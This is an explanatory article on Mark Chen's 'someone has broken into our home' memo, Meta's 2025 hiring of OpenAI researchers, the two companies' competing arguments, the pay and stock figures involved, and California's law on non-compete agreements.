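# Mark Chen's "someone has broken into our home" memo and Meta's hiring of OpenAI researchers

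## The memo and the hires that prompted it

On 28 June 2025 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to staff on Slack about colleagues who were leaving for Meta, which had hired eight OpenAI researchers in about two weeks. Chen compared the experience to a home burglary. Wired obtained the message, and other outlets soon repeated its contents.

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is a frontier lab, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Google DeepMind and Anthropic are others. OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Meta's leaders prefer the term superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability at most cognitive tasks, though O'Brien (2025), in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, treated the word as Meta's name for what its rivals call AGI. In March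 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in *Leadership updates* (2025) that Chen, a long-serving researcher at the company, would take on an expanded role in which he would drive scientific progress and "tightly integrate research and product development".

Pay at a frontier lab has several parts, and talk of Meta's offers often didn't distinguish between them. A signing bonus is money for joining, separate from salary and stock. Stock-based compensation is pay in shares or rights to shares, which vest over time, meaning the employee gradually comes to own them. Sometimes none of the stock vests until a new employee has stayed for a set period, called a vesting cliff. Total compensation is the sum of salary, bonuses and stock, but it can cover one year or the whole contract, so the same headline figure can describe very different offers.

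### Why Meta was hiring

Meta had fallen behind. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a larger one, Behemoth. In the announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reposted, Meta claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on widely used tests. It also claimed a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Within days LMArena's operators objected, in a statement that Willison (2025) also reposted, that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and they rewrote their leaderboard policies.

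Meanwhile, Meta kept delaying Behemoth. Fortune noted that Meta also had not yet released a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a written chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba all had one. This probably partly explains whom Meta pursued in June, since five of the eight researchers had helped build OpenAI's reasoning models.

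Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, led the recruiting himself. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by the AI news site The Decoder, disappointment with Llama 4 and the delays to Behemoth led him to assemble a team of 50, interview the candidates and seat the group near his office. Valinsky's *Mark Zuckerberg is reportedly recruiting a team to build a ‘superintelligence’* described meetings with experts at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto. Quartz, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that he also had a group chat with other Meta executives called "Recruiting Party". Zuckerberg had also tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the start-up Perplexity, but both turned him down.

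Meta made its largest purchase on 12 June, when it announced an investment in Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, along with a small group of other employees. As O'Brien reported, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, which valued Scale at over $29 billion. Wang had co-founded Scale in 2016, at 19, to supply the human labour that AI systems need, such as workers who draw boxes around pedestrians in street photographs so that self-driving cars can learn to recognise them. Scale later did similar work for language models, and it claimed every leading developer as a customer.

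In a later quarterly filing, Meta said it held a non-voting minority stake in Scale and had no significant influence over its operations. It booked $13.79 billion of the total as an equity investment. Because the stake came without a vote, Meta presumably spent this much to get other things, including Wang. O'Brien compared the deal with earlier ones in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon had hired the leaders of AI start-ups (Inflection, Character.AI and Adept) without formally acquiring the companies.

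### Eight researchers in two weeks

In mid-June Altman said on a podcast that Meta was offering OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses, and that none of OpenAI's "best people" had accepted. On 25 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai from OpenAI's Zurich office. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the three departures, according to DealStreetAsia's *Meta poaches three OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence team'*, and Beyer confirmed the move on X.

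OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers* reports that the three had worked together at Google DeepMind, which they left to set up OpenAI's Zurich office in late 2024. OpenAI had therefore hired the whole group from a rival only months before Meta hired them away. They were known for the Vision Transformer, which uses the type of neural network behind modern language models to process images. It cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.

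Trapit Bansal left the same week. Bansal had joined OpenAI in 2022 and, according to The American Bazaar (2025), worked with Sutskever to start the company's research on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. The method underlies o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which Bansal helped create. Announcing the new job on X, Bansal wrote, "Superintelligence is now in sight".

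Four departures immediately preceded Chen's message. Meta signed Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren on Friday 27 June, according to a Bloomberg story in Fortune that cited unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. The Information first reported the news on Saturday, citing one unnamed person. Meta declined to comment to Bloomberg, and on Sunday Reuters (2025) could not immediately verify the report. Cheng Lu, an OpenAI engineer, called the departures a "huge loss" in a post on X and regretted that "the leadership didn't keep them". Lu had deleted the post by the time The Decoder (2025) quoted it.

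| Researcher | Work before joining Meta | How the move became public |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov, Xiaohua Zhai | Image models, including the Vision Transformer; set up OpenAI's Zurich office | Wall Street Journal, 25 June; OpenAI confirmed the departures |
| Trapit Bansal | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought; the "o-series" of reasoning models | Bansal's own post on X |
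| Jiahui Yu | Led the perception team; GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Unnamed sources, 28 June |
| Shuchao Bi | Led multimodal post-training; GPT-4o's voice mode, o4-mini | Unnamed sources, 28 June |
| Shengjia Zhao | Led synthetic data; ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-4.1, o3, the "mini" models | Unnamed sources, 28 June |
| Hongyu Ren | Led a post-training group; GPT-4o, o1-mini, o3, o3-mini, o4-mini | Unnamed sources, 28 June |

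Post-training is the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. "Multimodal" work covers images and sound as well as text, and synthetic data is training material that models generate. For Bansal and the last four researchers, most of these credits come from Zuckerberg, who was introducing them to Meta's staff and had good reason to make them sound impressive. Many people work on each big model, but the list still includes most of the models OpenAI was then selling.

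### What Chen wrote

Chen sent his message on the Saturday, the day after the four reportedly signed. "I feel a visceral feeling right now," he wrote, "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something." Quartz and Ngo (2025), *'I’ll fight to keep every one of you'*, both use that wording. Shibu (2025), *‘I’ll Fight to Keep Every One of You’*, has the smoother "I have a visceral feeling", and some later quotations may come from that version.

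All of these accounts depend on Wired's copy of the memo, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Neither OpenAI nor Meta responded to Wired's requests for comment (Ticong, 2025, *'Not Sitting Idly By'*).

After likening the hires to a burglary, Chen asked staff to trust that the leadership had not "been sitting idly by", and described working with Altman and others "around the clock to talk to those with offers". People Matters' *OpenAI gives ‘wellness week’ for drained out employees* reports Chen's claim that Meta had spent the past month trying "repeatedly (and mostly unsuccessfully)" to recruit some of OpenAI's strongest people. "Mostly unsuccessfully" may well be accurate, since many more people could have refused than the eight who accepted, but nobody outside the companies can check without a count of the offers. Chen's tone was very different from Altman's on the podcast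 less than two weeks earlier.

Chen wrote that OpenAI was "recalibrating comp" (compensation) and "scoping out creative ways to recognize and reward top talent". OpenAI later changed its pay. But Chen set a limit in the same message, promising to fight "to keep every one of you" though not "at the price of fairness to others". The American Bazaar also quoted Chen as claiming "high personal standards of fairness". If a company matches every outside offer, people who collect offers end up earning more than equally good colleagues who don't.

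The rest of the message was about what OpenAI should be doing. Chen thought the company was paying too much attention to "the cadence of regular product launches" and to month-by-month comparisons with its rivals. This is a striking complaint from someone whose job description, three months old, was to bring research and products closer together. The "real prize", Chen wrote, was "finding ways to compute" into intelligence, with many more supercomputers due later in the year. (The sentence lacks a verb in both Quartz and The American Bazaar; Chen presumably meant "turn compute", the processing power used to train AI, into intelligence.) Chen called building that intelligence "the main quest" and said "skirmishes with Meta are the side quest", using terms from video games, where the main quest carries the story and side quests are optional.

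Seven other research leaders added notes. One advised colleagues who faced pressure or "ridiculous exploding offers" from Meta's recruiters to "just tell them to back off, it's not nice to pressure people" over what might be the most important decision of their lives. Exploding offers lapse after a short deadline, leaving candidates little time to think or seek a counteroffer. The leader also offered to talk the decision through and claimed to know all about Meta's terms.

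Another leader expected Meta to use OpenAI's upcoming week off to push people "to make decisions fast and in isolation". OpenAI was mostly closing for the week so that staff could rest, though executives planned to keep working. Some employees had been working up to 80 hours a week, according to Wired's reporting as relayed in The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*. Adam Goldberg, a product manager at OpenAI, said that the company had planned the break, and that stopping everything at once meant nobody would feel left out.

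### Zuckerberg's list

On Monday 30 June, two days after Chen's message, Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in a memo to Meta's staff. MSL combined the teams building Meta's Llama models, its AI product teams, its long-standing research group FAIR and a new lab for the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer and head of MSL. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, joined to lead it with Wang and took charge of products and applied research. Zuckerberg said the aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone" and that he wanted the new lab to reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

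The memo then named eleven recruits, each with a line on what they had built elsewhere. Siegler, in *Zuck's Eleven*, counted seven from OpenAI, two from Google, one from Anthropic and one from the start-up Sesame. The press had already reported the moves of five of the seven OpenAI hires, Bansal, Bi, Ren, Yu and Zhao. The other two were Huiwen Chang, who had co-created GPT-4o's image generation, and Ji Lin, who had worked on several models including o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

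Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai were missing from the list, and Zuckerberg gave no reason. This is why the reported totals disagree. The press was reporting eight hires from OpenAI when Chen wrote. Zuckerberg listed seven, and Siegler reached ten by adding the three from Zurich to those seven. None of these totals includes Wang or Friedman, who came from elsewhere, or Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence. Bloomberg reported on 28 June that Gross was heading to Wang's team, but Zuckerberg's memo did not mention Gross, and firmer news of the move came only on 3 July.

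Zuckerberg's memo also leaked, but it is better attested than Chen's. Fortune printed the full text, CNBC obtained a copy, and Bloomberg's reporters reviewed it for Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Group, More Hires* (2025). Meta then confirmed part of the story publicly. In late July Zuckerberg named Zhao chief scientist of the new group (Wagner, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*, 2025). On 30 July, in the prepared remarks for Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg described MSL to investors and introduced Wang, Friedman and Zhao as its leaders. In those remarks he did not name the other recruits or say how much Meta had offered them.

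## OpenAI's case: mission first, with higher pay shared fairly

Altman answered Zuckerberg's list within two days, in a Slack message to OpenAI's staff. Wired saw this message too, and other outlets quoted it from Wired's report. Altman called Meta's conduct "somewhat distasteful" and expected things to "get even crazier in the future", but he mostly argued for staying at OpenAI. He said that its researchers expect the company to build AGI first and care how it does so, and that a lab that gives enormous sums to a few people will damage its own culture.

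Altman granted that the industry would always have "some mercenaries" but predicted that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", a line quoted by Jackson (2025) in *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’*. The idea is that people who join a lab for money will leave it for more money, while people who join for a goal will leave only if another lab looks more likely to reach it. Altman didn't think Meta did, because he expected it to move on to its "next flavor of the week" or go back to "defending their social moat", meaning its hold on social media. His view has some support, since Meta took its present name in 2021 to mark a commitment to virtual reality, while OpenAI has worked towards AGI since 2015. But Jackson also points to OpenAI's shift towards a for-profit structure and its deals with the US Department of Defense, which look like ordinary corporate ambition. A researcher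 who cares how AGI is built could count both against OpenAI.

Altman also wrote that Meta's approach would "lead to very deep cultural problems", probably because large pay gaps discourage teamwork. Building a frontier model takes a large group, and OpenAI listed more than 20 "foundational researchers" for o1 alone. If a company pays two of those 20 many times what the others earn because a rival approached them, the other 18 learn that they can get a raise by finding an outside offer, and they have less reason to share credit or help colleagues. The hiring company faces a similar problem, since its newcomers earn far more than its long-serving staff. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg’s AI recruitment drive* that Altman therefore promised to raise pay "fairly and not just for people who Meta happened to target". Chen had set much the same limit in his memo.

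Altman's message also told staff that OpenAI's stock had much more "upside" than Meta's, which complicates the talk of missionaries. Anyone who believes OpenAI will reach AGI first should also expect its shares to become very valuable, so that belief is a reason to stay whether someone cares about the mission or the money. An outsider can't tell which motive kept a given person.

### Did Meta miss the "top people"?

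In mid-June Altman said that none of OpenAI's "best people" had accepted Meta's offers. After the departures he conceded that a "few great people" had gone, but claimed that Meta "didn't get their top people and had to go quite far down their list". The first claim was about how OpenAI ranked its own staff, while the second was about how Meta ranked its targets, and only Meta has that list. OpenAI could have lost people it badly needed even if Meta wanted others more.

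Cheng Lu, the OpenAI engineer who called the departures a "huge loss", clearly thought that it had. Lu's post deserves some weight because it contradicted the company's position, but one engineer's view of four colleagues doesn't establish how they compared with OpenAI's other researchers.

Meta's choice of chief scientist is better evidence. In late July, Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, who had co-authored the original ChatGPT research paper and was one of o1's foundational researchers. According to Wagner, Zuckerberg wrote that Zhao "co-founded the new lab and has been our lead scientist from day one". If so, Meta already had its lead scientist when Altman told staff that it had missed its top people.

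However, Wagner also reported that Meta had been looking for a chief scientist for months, which fits Altman's comment in the same message that he had "lost track" of how many OpenAI people Meta had tried to recruit for that job. (Jackson thought Altman meant Alexandr Wang's job, but Wang was chief AI officer, and Zhao reports to him.) Quite possibly several people turned Meta down before it hired someone very good. In that case Altman was right about Meta's list, but his June remark was out of date within two weeks, unless by "best people" he meant a small group without Zhao.

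Chen gave the fullest defence of OpenAI's version in December 2025, on a podcast with the technology journalist Ashlee Vance. He said that Meta had pursued half of his direct reports and that all of them had declined (Roytburg, 2025, *Inside Silicon Valley’s ‘soup wars’*). A chief research officer's direct reports are presumably among the most senior researchers in the company, so this is real support for Altman. But anyone who had accepted would no longer have been reporting to Chen by December, so if he was counting his current team, it could not have included anyone who accepted. The claim means much more if he was counting the people who reported to him in June, and it is unclear from Roytburg's account which he meant.

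Chen also said that even among people with offers from Meta, he had not heard anyone say that AGI would be "developed at Meta first". This is the most concrete form of the missionary argument, and it may well be true. But these people were talking to a senior executive at their own company, and few would have told him they expected a rival to win.

The podcast is better remembered for Chen's story that Zuckerberg "hand-cooked" soup and delivered it in person to researchers he wanted to hire from OpenAI. Chen was shocked at first, but he later adopted the idea and now brings soup to people he hopes to hire from Meta. He buys it from Daeho, a Korean restaurant, instead of cooking it, saying "Michelin-star soup" is better. The story shows that OpenAI was recruiting from Meta by the end of the year, which makes it harder to read the burglary comparison in Chen's memo as a general view of how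 labs should behave.

### What OpenAI changed

The promised pay rise came in August 2025, on the eve of GPT-5's release. Altman told staff on Slack that about 1,000 people, roughly a third of the full-time workforce, would receive a special award in quarterly payments over two years. The award went to researchers and software engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety, who could take it in cash, stock or both. NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout* and People Matters' *OpenAI to award stock and cash bonuses to 1,000 employees* both took the details from The Verge. Top researchers were to get "mid-single-digit millions" of dollars, and engineers hundreds of thousands.

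Those sums appear to cover the whole two years. If so, a researcher with an award of $5 million would receive eight payments of $625,000. The $100 million signing bonuses that Altman said Meta was offering were twenty times as large as that award, and OpenAI was not trying to match them.

Altman had promised fairness, and the award went far beyond the people Meta had approached. But it left out two thirds of the company, and the top awards were perhaps ten times those of many engineers. Altman explained the award by "the movement in the market", so in effect market movements determined which teams got more. This is a weaker kind of fairness than equal treatment, but it avoids paying people for collecting outside offers.

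OpenAI also let new employees receive their stock sooner. Companies in the industry usually make new hires wait twelve months before any stock vests, a period called the vesting cliff. OpenAI had cut its cliff to six months in April 2025, and in December it told staff that it was removing the cliff. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the aim was to encourage new employees to take risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). A new hire who fears dismissal before any stock vests may well choose a safe project over an ambitious one.

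Removing the vesting cliff makes it easier to recruit people but does nothing to keep them, because new employees can then leave after a few months and take some stock with them. That makes it an odd measure for a company mainly worried about a rival luring away its staff. Competition for new hires explains it better, especially since xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had made a similar change that summer (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*).

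### How much stock OpenAI gives its staff

Most of the pay is in stock. OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million across about 4,000 employees in 2025, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Fore compared this with Google before it went public, where the average was about $250,000 in today's dollars.

Multiplying $1.5 million by 4,000 gives $6 billion, which is also what OpenAI expected to spend, according to Nusca. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reported 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion from audited accounts. Dividing $6 billion by that revenue gives 46%, the share that Fore reported. The figures agree, but those for pay all come from the Wall Street Journal, and at least some of them were forecasts made before the year ended. Zitron did not publish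 a final figure for stock.

| Period | Stock-based compensation | Revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4.4 billion | $3.7 billion | 119% |
| 2025 | About $6 billion (expected) | $13.07 billion | 46% |
| January to March 2026 | Over $2.3 billion | $5.7 billion | About 40% |

The 2026 figures come from documents that OpenAI gave its shareholders, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Stock-based compensation had more than doubled in a year, but it fell as a share of revenue because revenue had tripled. At the first-quarter rate, it would total a little over $9 billion for the year. That is close to plan, since OpenAI had told investors to expect stock-based compensation to rise by about $3 billion a year through 2030, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*.

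A public filing for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, would give firmer numbers. OpenAI filed its IPO paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026, but confidentially (Associated Press, *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’*, 2026). In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By 1 December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Until a filing is public, leaks and investor documents are the best evidence.

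Start-ups like to pay people in stock because it uses hardly any cash. The cost falls on existing shareholders. Muppidi and Mascarenhas explain in *AI Investors’ Dilution Dilemma; Dueling Open Letters for Maguire* that issuing new shares to employees dilutes a company's investors, leaving them with a smaller part of it. In autumn 2025 OpenAI reportedly set aside stock equal to 10% of the company for employee grants. That was worth about $50 billion at the October valuation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI earmarks $50 billion for employee stock grant pool, The Information reports* (2026), and came on top of $80 billion in stock that had already vested. If annual grants start at $6 billion and grow by $3 billion a year, and the share price doesn't change, the new pool will last about four years.

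OpenAI's share price has probably risen. The company was valued at $500 billion in October 2025 and, according to Garfinkle (2026) in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, at $852 billion by the following June. Part of any such rise is new money from investors, so the price per share rises less than the valuation, and employees can't sell shares in a private company as freely as Meta's staff can sell theirs. Still, people who stayed because Altman promised them upside have had little reason to complain so far.

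### Money against money

Jackson objected, "When Meta dangles cash, it's mercenary; when OpenAI does, it's mission." In the same message in which he criticised Meta for competing with money, Altman announced that OpenAI was reviewing pay and praised the prospects of its stock. The August award followed five weeks later. TechSpot, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes it as a retention bonus prompted by Meta's hiring of more than 20 OpenAI employees.

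The objection is right that OpenAI does not rely on conviction alone. It was paying heavily before Meta's campaign began. Its stock-based compensation reached $4.4 billion in 2024, more than five times the 2023 figure, according to The Information. OpenAI also first shortened its vesting cliff in April 2025, before Meta's June hires. Those hires therefore caused neither change, though competition among the labs in general may have contributed to both.

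Meta may have had little effect even on the 2025 total. Before the August award, OpenAI had projected that stock-based compensation would be 45% of 2025 revenue, and the later figure was 46%. On revenue of $13.07 billion, one percentage point is about $130 million, which is small compared with $6 billion. The comparison is rough. Revenue may not have matched the plan, and some of the award may not show up in the 2025 figure, because employees could take it in cash and most of the payments were due in 2026 and 2027. Still, it suggests that Meta's hiring changed who got extra money, and when, more than it changed the total.

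OpenAI's best reply is that Altman promised to share higher pay fairly, not to keep money out of the matter, and to a reasonable extent he kept that promise. The gap between the two companies' offers also counts in his favour, because if his account of Meta's offers was even roughly right, some researchers turned down many times what the August award would pay them. Some may have stayed for the mission. Others may already have held enough OpenAI stock that staying looked like the better financial choice, but we can't tell how many without knowing what they held.

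## Meta's case: an open market for a few scarce people

A researcher who left OpenAI in June 2025 might be giving up stock that would soon be worth far more, so Meta had to offer a good reason to come. Zuckerberg thought it had two besides money, which he gave in a mid-July interview with Jessica Lessin, editor-in-chief of The Information. Siegler's *Meta's AI Relativity Theory* quotes the interview at length.

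One attraction was computing power. Zuckerberg said that people he recruited for other parts of Meta used to ask how big their role would be, while AI researchers wanted "the fewest number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs", the chips that train AI models. Researchers with more chips can run more and larger experiments, and Zuckerberg expected Meta to have "by far the most compute per researcher". Palazzolo noted in *Zuckerberg Says His AI Will Solve ‘Simpler Things’ Than Its Rivals* that a shortage of Nvidia chips sometimes holds back firms such as OpenAI.

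The other was the chance to build a new lab from scratch instead of working on another company's old infrastructure. Siegler called this a "classic attempt to turn a weakness" into a strength, since Meta was starting again only because Llama 4 had disappointed.

Zuckerberg also explained his theory of team size on Meta's July earnings call. He said hundreds or thousands of people can usefully work on Instagram or the advertising system, because each can test a change without understanding the whole. For superintelligence research he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head". He told Lessin that this meant perhaps 50 or 70 people, and by June 2026 he was talking about a dozen or two, according to *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs* (Çıtak, 2026). If he is right, a lab can't replace the best people with a larger number of less capable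 ones, so it makes sense to pay a great deal for a few.

All of this comes from the man doing the recruiting. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors on the same call that the company's chips served advertising and recommendations as well as model training, so a researcher's share depended on how Meta divided them. Siegler pointed out that Google could afford to match the offer of computing power. The Decoder, citing Wired, reported that some OpenAI staff doubted they would have as much influence at Meta. Computing power probably did attract people, but for some of them the money had to make up for other drawbacks.

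### Why one researcher might be worth $100 million

Few people can do this work. It takes strong software engineering, a command of the underlying mathematics, and experience of running systems with thousands of chips, said Daniela Rus, director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, in a Washington Post report that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* (2025). These skills take years to learn, and only the largest labs have the machines to practise running systems of that size. A company that has fallen behind can't train its own experts in time, so it has to hire them from the labs that are ahead.

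Meta could also afford them. It expected capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025, much of it on data centres. Andrew Ng, who led the Google Brain research team when it began in 2011, argued in *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M* that when a company spends so much on hardware, spending "a few extra billion dollars on salaries" to use it well is not irrational. If Meta had hired 70 people at $75 million a year each, the average rate in the four-year, $300 million packages that Wired reported that summer, it would have paid $5.25 billion a year. That is less than 8% of the midpoint of its expected capital spending, and most recruits surely cost much less.

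Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto's business school, looked at the possible return instead. Meta made $62.4 billion in profit in 2024. If the right person could raise that by 10%, Goldfarb told the Washington Post, $100 million would be too little. But it is very uncertain whether anyone could. Goldfarb added that nobody knows how much AI will change, so it is "not obvious" whether these people are overpaid or underpaid. Li didn't expect generative AI to contribute much to Meta's revenue in 2025 or 2026, so any return would have to come later.

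The hiring had drawbacks besides the expense. Amy Anton, who used to run North American recruiting for Google DeepMind, compared a famous hire to a star quarterback who draws other players to a team, but warned that a "trophy case of researchers" is not enough and that existing staff may feel undervalued. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) reports that Meta's research engineers earned up to $440,000 in base salary, and that stock and bonuses could double or triple that. Someone on $75 million a year would earn more than fifty times as much as the best paid of them. This gap gives some support to Altman's warning about culture, but that warning is about Meta's prospects and doesn't show that Meta did anything wrong.

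### What Meta offered

Altman said on the podcast *Uncapped*, which his brother hosts, that Meta was offering "a lot of people" at OpenAI "like $100M signing bonuses" and "more than that comp per year". Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025) reported this as bonuses of up to $100 million plus even larger annual pay. Siegler, in *$100M AI Signing Bonuses*, found the annual pay claim even harder to believe than the bonus claim, and suspected that Altman meant a total of over $100 million including the bonus.

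Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied at a company-wide meeting on 26 June, in remarks obtained by The Verge. "Sam is just being dishonest here," he told staff (Shibu, 2025, *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*). He said Altman made it sound as if everyone got such offers, when Meta had only "a small number of leadership roles" to fill at a premium. He also said that the money was not a signing bonus but "all these different things", and that Altman was making counter-offers.

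Bosworth conceded a good deal in his reply. According to Wired, as relayed by *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, he told employees that Meta had offered some new hires $100 million in total compensation. He also exaggerated the claim he was denying, since Altman had said "a lot of people", not everyone. But his point about counter-offers is a good one, because if OpenAI was bidding for the same researchers, it was taking part in the market its leaders complained about.

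Lucas Beyer, one of the three researchers from Zurich, wrote on X that they had not received $100 million signing bonuses and called the rumour "fake news". Beyer was in a position to know, but Altman had not named the three, and the denial addressed only signing bonuses, not total pay.

Most of the reporting, which Siegler collected, supports Bosworth on the form of the offers and Altman on their rough size. On 10 June, a week before the podcast, the New York Times described packages of seven to nine figures for dozens of researchers at several companies. The Wall Street Journal then reported $100 million packages for "some people". In late June the New York Times added that Meta had contacted more than 45 researchers at OpenAI and made formal offers to some, at least one of them as high as $100 million. The Information described eight-figure cash signing bonuses (at least $10 million but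 less than $100 million), plus eight figures in stock each year. One New York Times article said that signing bonuses topped $100 million, but it gave no source, and Siegler thought it was probably repeating Altman.

Press reports in July gave larger figures for pay. Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind its AI features), would get $200 million over several years. Wired reported offers of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, and said at least ten had gone to OpenAI staff. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called such statements false and said people had "misrepresented" the packages "all over the place". Zuckerberg also told Lessin that many of the numbers were inaccurate, but in the same interview defended doing "whatever it takes" to get the best researchers.

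*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counted ten researchers who had moved from OpenAI to Meta by then and reported that Meta had offered none of them $300 million. If both that and Wired's report are right, the OpenAI staff who got offers of that size stayed at OpenAI. This would fit Altman's claim that Meta's first choices turned it down, and the $300 million figure, though the most famous, would be little guide to what Meta paid those who left.

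There is good evidence that Meta offered at least a few people $100 million or more in total, since several newsrooms reported it and Bosworth more or less agreed. The claim that it offered a $100 million signing bonus rests on Altman's word. Wired's unnamed sources gave the $300 million figure, but a named spokesperson with an obvious interest denied it, and we can't settle the dispute without seeing a contract.

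### How a package of this size works

Meta's pay packages consist of a signing bonus, a base salary and Meta stock, according to Bloomberg's account as summarised in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. The stock usually depends on performance and may take longer to vest than the typical four years. Meta may also vary the payout according to its share price. Some offers included money to replace stock the recruit would lose by leaving another company, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. This helps explain why so much of the pay might come at the start.

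Suppose Meta offers someone $300 million over four years, an average of $75 million a year. The split below is invented, but its signing bonus is within the range The Information described.

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing bonus | $36 million | None | $36 million |
| Salary | $1 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| Stock that vests | $65 million | $65 million | $260 million |
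| Total | $102 million | $66 million | $300 million |

The recruit gets $102 million in the first year, but only about a third of that is the signing bonus. An OpenAI researcher who heard "over $100 million in the first year" from a colleague could easily have passed it on as a $100 million signing bonus. This may be how Altman got the figure, though Bosworth thought Altman was exaggerating on purpose.

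Someone who leaves after exactly one year keeps the first $65 million of stock but forfeits the other $195 million and any future salary. The contract might also require them to repay part of the bonus. If the stock vested over five years instead of four, they would forfeit $208 million. Someone who stays but misses the performance targets might also get less than $300 million. That figure is therefore closer to a maximum than a guaranteed amount, unless Meta's share price rises.

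Wired reported that the stock vests immediately, according to The Decoder, while Bloomberg reported that it vests slowly. They may be describing different people, since Wired's report was about leadership offers and Bloomberg's was about the new hires in general. If all the stock in the example vested at once, the first year would be worth $297 million, so Wired's first-year figure of just over $100 million makes more sense if only part of it vested immediately.

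### Did Meta steal anything?

Chen wrote that it felt as if someone had "stolen something", but in most cases a company in California can't hold its employees to a promise not to join a rival. Section 16600 of the state's *Business and Professions Code* voids, with some exceptions, every contract that restrains anyone from engaging in "a lawful profession, trade, or business". The rule dates from the nineteenth century, according to the law firm Littler. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court held that it covers non-compete agreements, as such promises are known. Lawmakers later wrote that ruling into the statute, which now voids these agreements "no matter how narrowly tailored", according to Horvitz & Levy's *Legislature codifies Supreme Court opinion on noncompete agreements* (2023). California's rule would not normally apply to the three researchers who worked in Zurich.

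Employers can't safely get round this by agreeing not to recruit each other's staff. In September 2010 the federal government sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements of this kind, and settled with them the same day. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the settlement, pairs of these companies had agreed not to "cold call" each other's employees, which meant approaching people who had not applied for a job. Apple kept Google on a "Do Not Call List", for example. The department argued that this deprived workers of information and better jobs. The settlement barred the companies from any agreement that limited competition for employees.

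Technical workers then brought a class action against the same six companies and Lucasfilm. In 2014 the judge, Lucy Koh, rejected a $324.5 million settlement with four of them as too small. The plaintiffs' expert had estimated the lost wages at $3.05 billion, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlements*. No trial tested that estimate. In September 2015 Koh approved a $415 million settlement for more than 64,000 workers, according to Fox Business' *Judge approves $415 million settlement in suit alleging Apple, Google colluded*.

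The 2014 order also shows why executives wanted these agreements. Pixar's president, Edward Catmull, testified that recruiting from one another "messes up the pay structure", and George Lucas said that Lucasfilm could not afford "a bidding war". Chen had much the same worry when he promised not to keep people "at the price of fairness to others". The worry is reasonable, but companies are legally expected to deal with it separately. OpenAI raised pay for far more people than Meta had approached.

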